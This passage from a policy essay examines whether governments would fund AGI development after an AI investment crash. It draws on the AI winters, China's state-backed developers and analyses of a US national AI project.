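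This is fairly weak evidence about what would happen in a slump, because Congress had little reason to pay for work that investors were already funding with hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Would rivalry be enough?

A government that thinks a rival might build AGI first has a reason to fund it even if it won't make a profit. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". Some AI already has military value. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes an openly available model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Such a model would matter to the Pentagon even if no business paid for one.

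The Congressional Research Service found that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had three advantages besides money: each responded to a foreign threat, had a single clear goal, and made something for the government's own use. AGI development also responds to a foreign threat. But people disagree about what would count as AGI, so its goal is much less clear than landing on the Moon, and most of its customers would be private. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

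The energy programmes of the 1970s may be a better comparison. After the oil shocks, the US government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, partly because falling oil prices had weakened the commercial case for synthetic fuels and the Reagan administration didn't support it.

A crash in AI could also make officials less willing to fund AGI, because it might convince them that AGI was far away. Suppose a government thinks that getting AGI before its rival is worth $2 trillion, and that a five-year programme at $35 billion a year would raise its chances by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is $200 billion and the cost is $175 billion, so the programme is worth funding. If a crash persuades the government that the programme would add only 5 points, the expected benefit falls to $100 billion,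 and the programme is no longer worth funding.

Cheap compute could reverse that answer. At the post-crash price of $17 billion a year, the programme would cost $85 billion in total, which is less than the reduced benefit. But the government would have to be willing to start spending just as everyone else was leaving, and public funders of AI have not usually done that.

### The AI winters

AI research has gone through two periods of lost funding, which researchers call "AI winters". Governments paid for much of the research before both, and they made many of the cuts.

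In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. Britain then ended support for AI research at most of its universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had hoped for a system that pilots could talk to. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one that understood only a restricted form of English, and in the mid-1970s DARPA ended funding worth about $3 million a year, roughly $20 million in today's money.

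The second AI winter followed a programme that rivalry with Japan had helped to create. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, which eventually cost more than ¥50 billion, and DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman found that the agency spent an extra $1 billion on it over ten years. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle and an AI assistant for pilots. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought AI had been oversold and cut its funding sharply. Much of the initiative's remaining money went to faster computers instead.

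Both AI winters started during the Cold War, so military rivalry didn't protect research from disappointed officials. The second is an especially close parallel because private customers and public funders lost confidence at about the same time.

History probably won't repeat exactly, because AI in 1974 and 1987 could do very little that an army needed, whereas current models write software and find security flaws. A government could therefore keep paying for AI after a crash. But it might well fund cyber tools and drones and not AGI research, much as DARPA kept buying computers after it gave up on thinking machines.

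### China's mixture of public and private money

China offers a test of whether state support can free developers from the need for profits. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The report argues for tougher measures against these companies, but company accounts support its claim about losses. Zhipu lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million yuan, according to its prospectus. In spring 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in a combined total of at least 1.8 billion yuan, enough to cover about seven months of losses at the 2024 rate.

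Public money matters most to small companies like Zhipu. In January 2025 China created a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. A month later Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, funded mostly by its shopping and cloud businesses. China's largest developers therefore depend on a parent company's profits, as Google DeepMind does. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judged that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded that of US federal and state governments, but that American private investment was far larger than China's.

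The state may also want a different kind of return. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the USCC, reports that most Chinese developers release their models openly and charge much less than foreign competitors. People had already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wide use brings improvements, which attract more users, and it also helps Chinese manufacturers adopt AI. On this view, a developer can lose money for years while the country gains. USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) describes a similar pattern across Chinese industry, in which heavy state funding and a willingness to adapt overcame earlier failures.

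Even so, Chinese developers have started to look for revenue. The House committees found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and say that a "monetization phase" has already begun. State support seems to have only delayed the commercial pressure on these companies.

China's AI industry has ample funding but limited access to advanced chips, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. A government can cover a shortfall in a developer's budget much faster than it can build a chip industry.

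China's closeness to the frontier is also weak evidence of what public money could achieve alone, because followers can copy methods that others paid to discover. Epoch AI found that the best openly available models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026, but the House committees attribute much of Chinese developers' apparent progress to training on the outputs of American models. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese developers would have to find more of the new methods themselves, which would cost more.

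### What would change if the state paid

A national project could speed up AGI development by pooling chips that are now divided among rival projects. Berg and Ho calculated that the US government could complete a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend at the time. About a year of that lead would come from pooling alone, because one organisation would have four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project. Pooling would provide this gain only once, since no rivals' chips would be left to add.

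Berg and Ho's estimate assumes ample money and political support, which a government might not provide after a crash. The estimate also dates from July 2025, and the nine large cloud companies now spend about four times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed for the project. Berg and Ho also say that large training runs need preparatory experiments, which take time however many chips are available.

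Some supporters of public oversight would want the project to go more slowly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to stop a new model's training, and regular checkpoints at which staff must show it is safe to continue. A company with investors to repay has less freedom to wait than a government. Barnett and Scher doubt that a government would use that freedom, because a project created to beat China would be under military pressure to hurry.

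Secrecy would almost certainly increase. Companies struggle to protect their models from foreign spies, and a government can vet staff and guard buildings in ways companies can't. Belfield ranks a national project first on security for this reason. But secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. During the Manhattan Project, the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the project a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it. An allied partnership would probably be more open, since several parliaments would have to approve the money.

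Competitors could lose access to the frontier altogether if the project took most of the advanced chips. Supporters of centralisation see an advantage in this, because developers that aren't racing one another have less reason to cut corners on safety. Adam Thierer opposes political control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and says that people have called for such control of every major new technology, usually in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. Customers would also lose the competition between developers that has been pushing prices down. They could still use Chinese models, so an American monopoly wouldn't be worldwide.

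The sharpest disagreement is over who could be trusted with AGI. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men now control, and wants the public to own it. Voters in a democracy can remove their government, while Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes on most shareholder matters. Critics reply that a government already has an army and a police force, and that AGI could help its leaders stay in power without the cooperation of soldiers or officials.

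Barnett and Scher compare the risks of a US national project with those of leaving development to lightly regulated companies. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low under a national project and high under companies. They rate the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian government as high under a national project and medium under companies. Belfield ranks a national project worst of his three options on misuse, but he means misuse by whoever runs the AI. So he agrees with Barnett and Scher that state control would make AGI harder to steal but more dangerous in the hands of its owner.

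Hastings-Woodhouse's board is meant to limit that danger, and it would get its authority from Congress so that the president couldn't simply overrule it. Congress would also have to renew the project's funding every year, which would give it a second way to stop the project if it went wrong. But the research could also lose its funding if the political mood changed.
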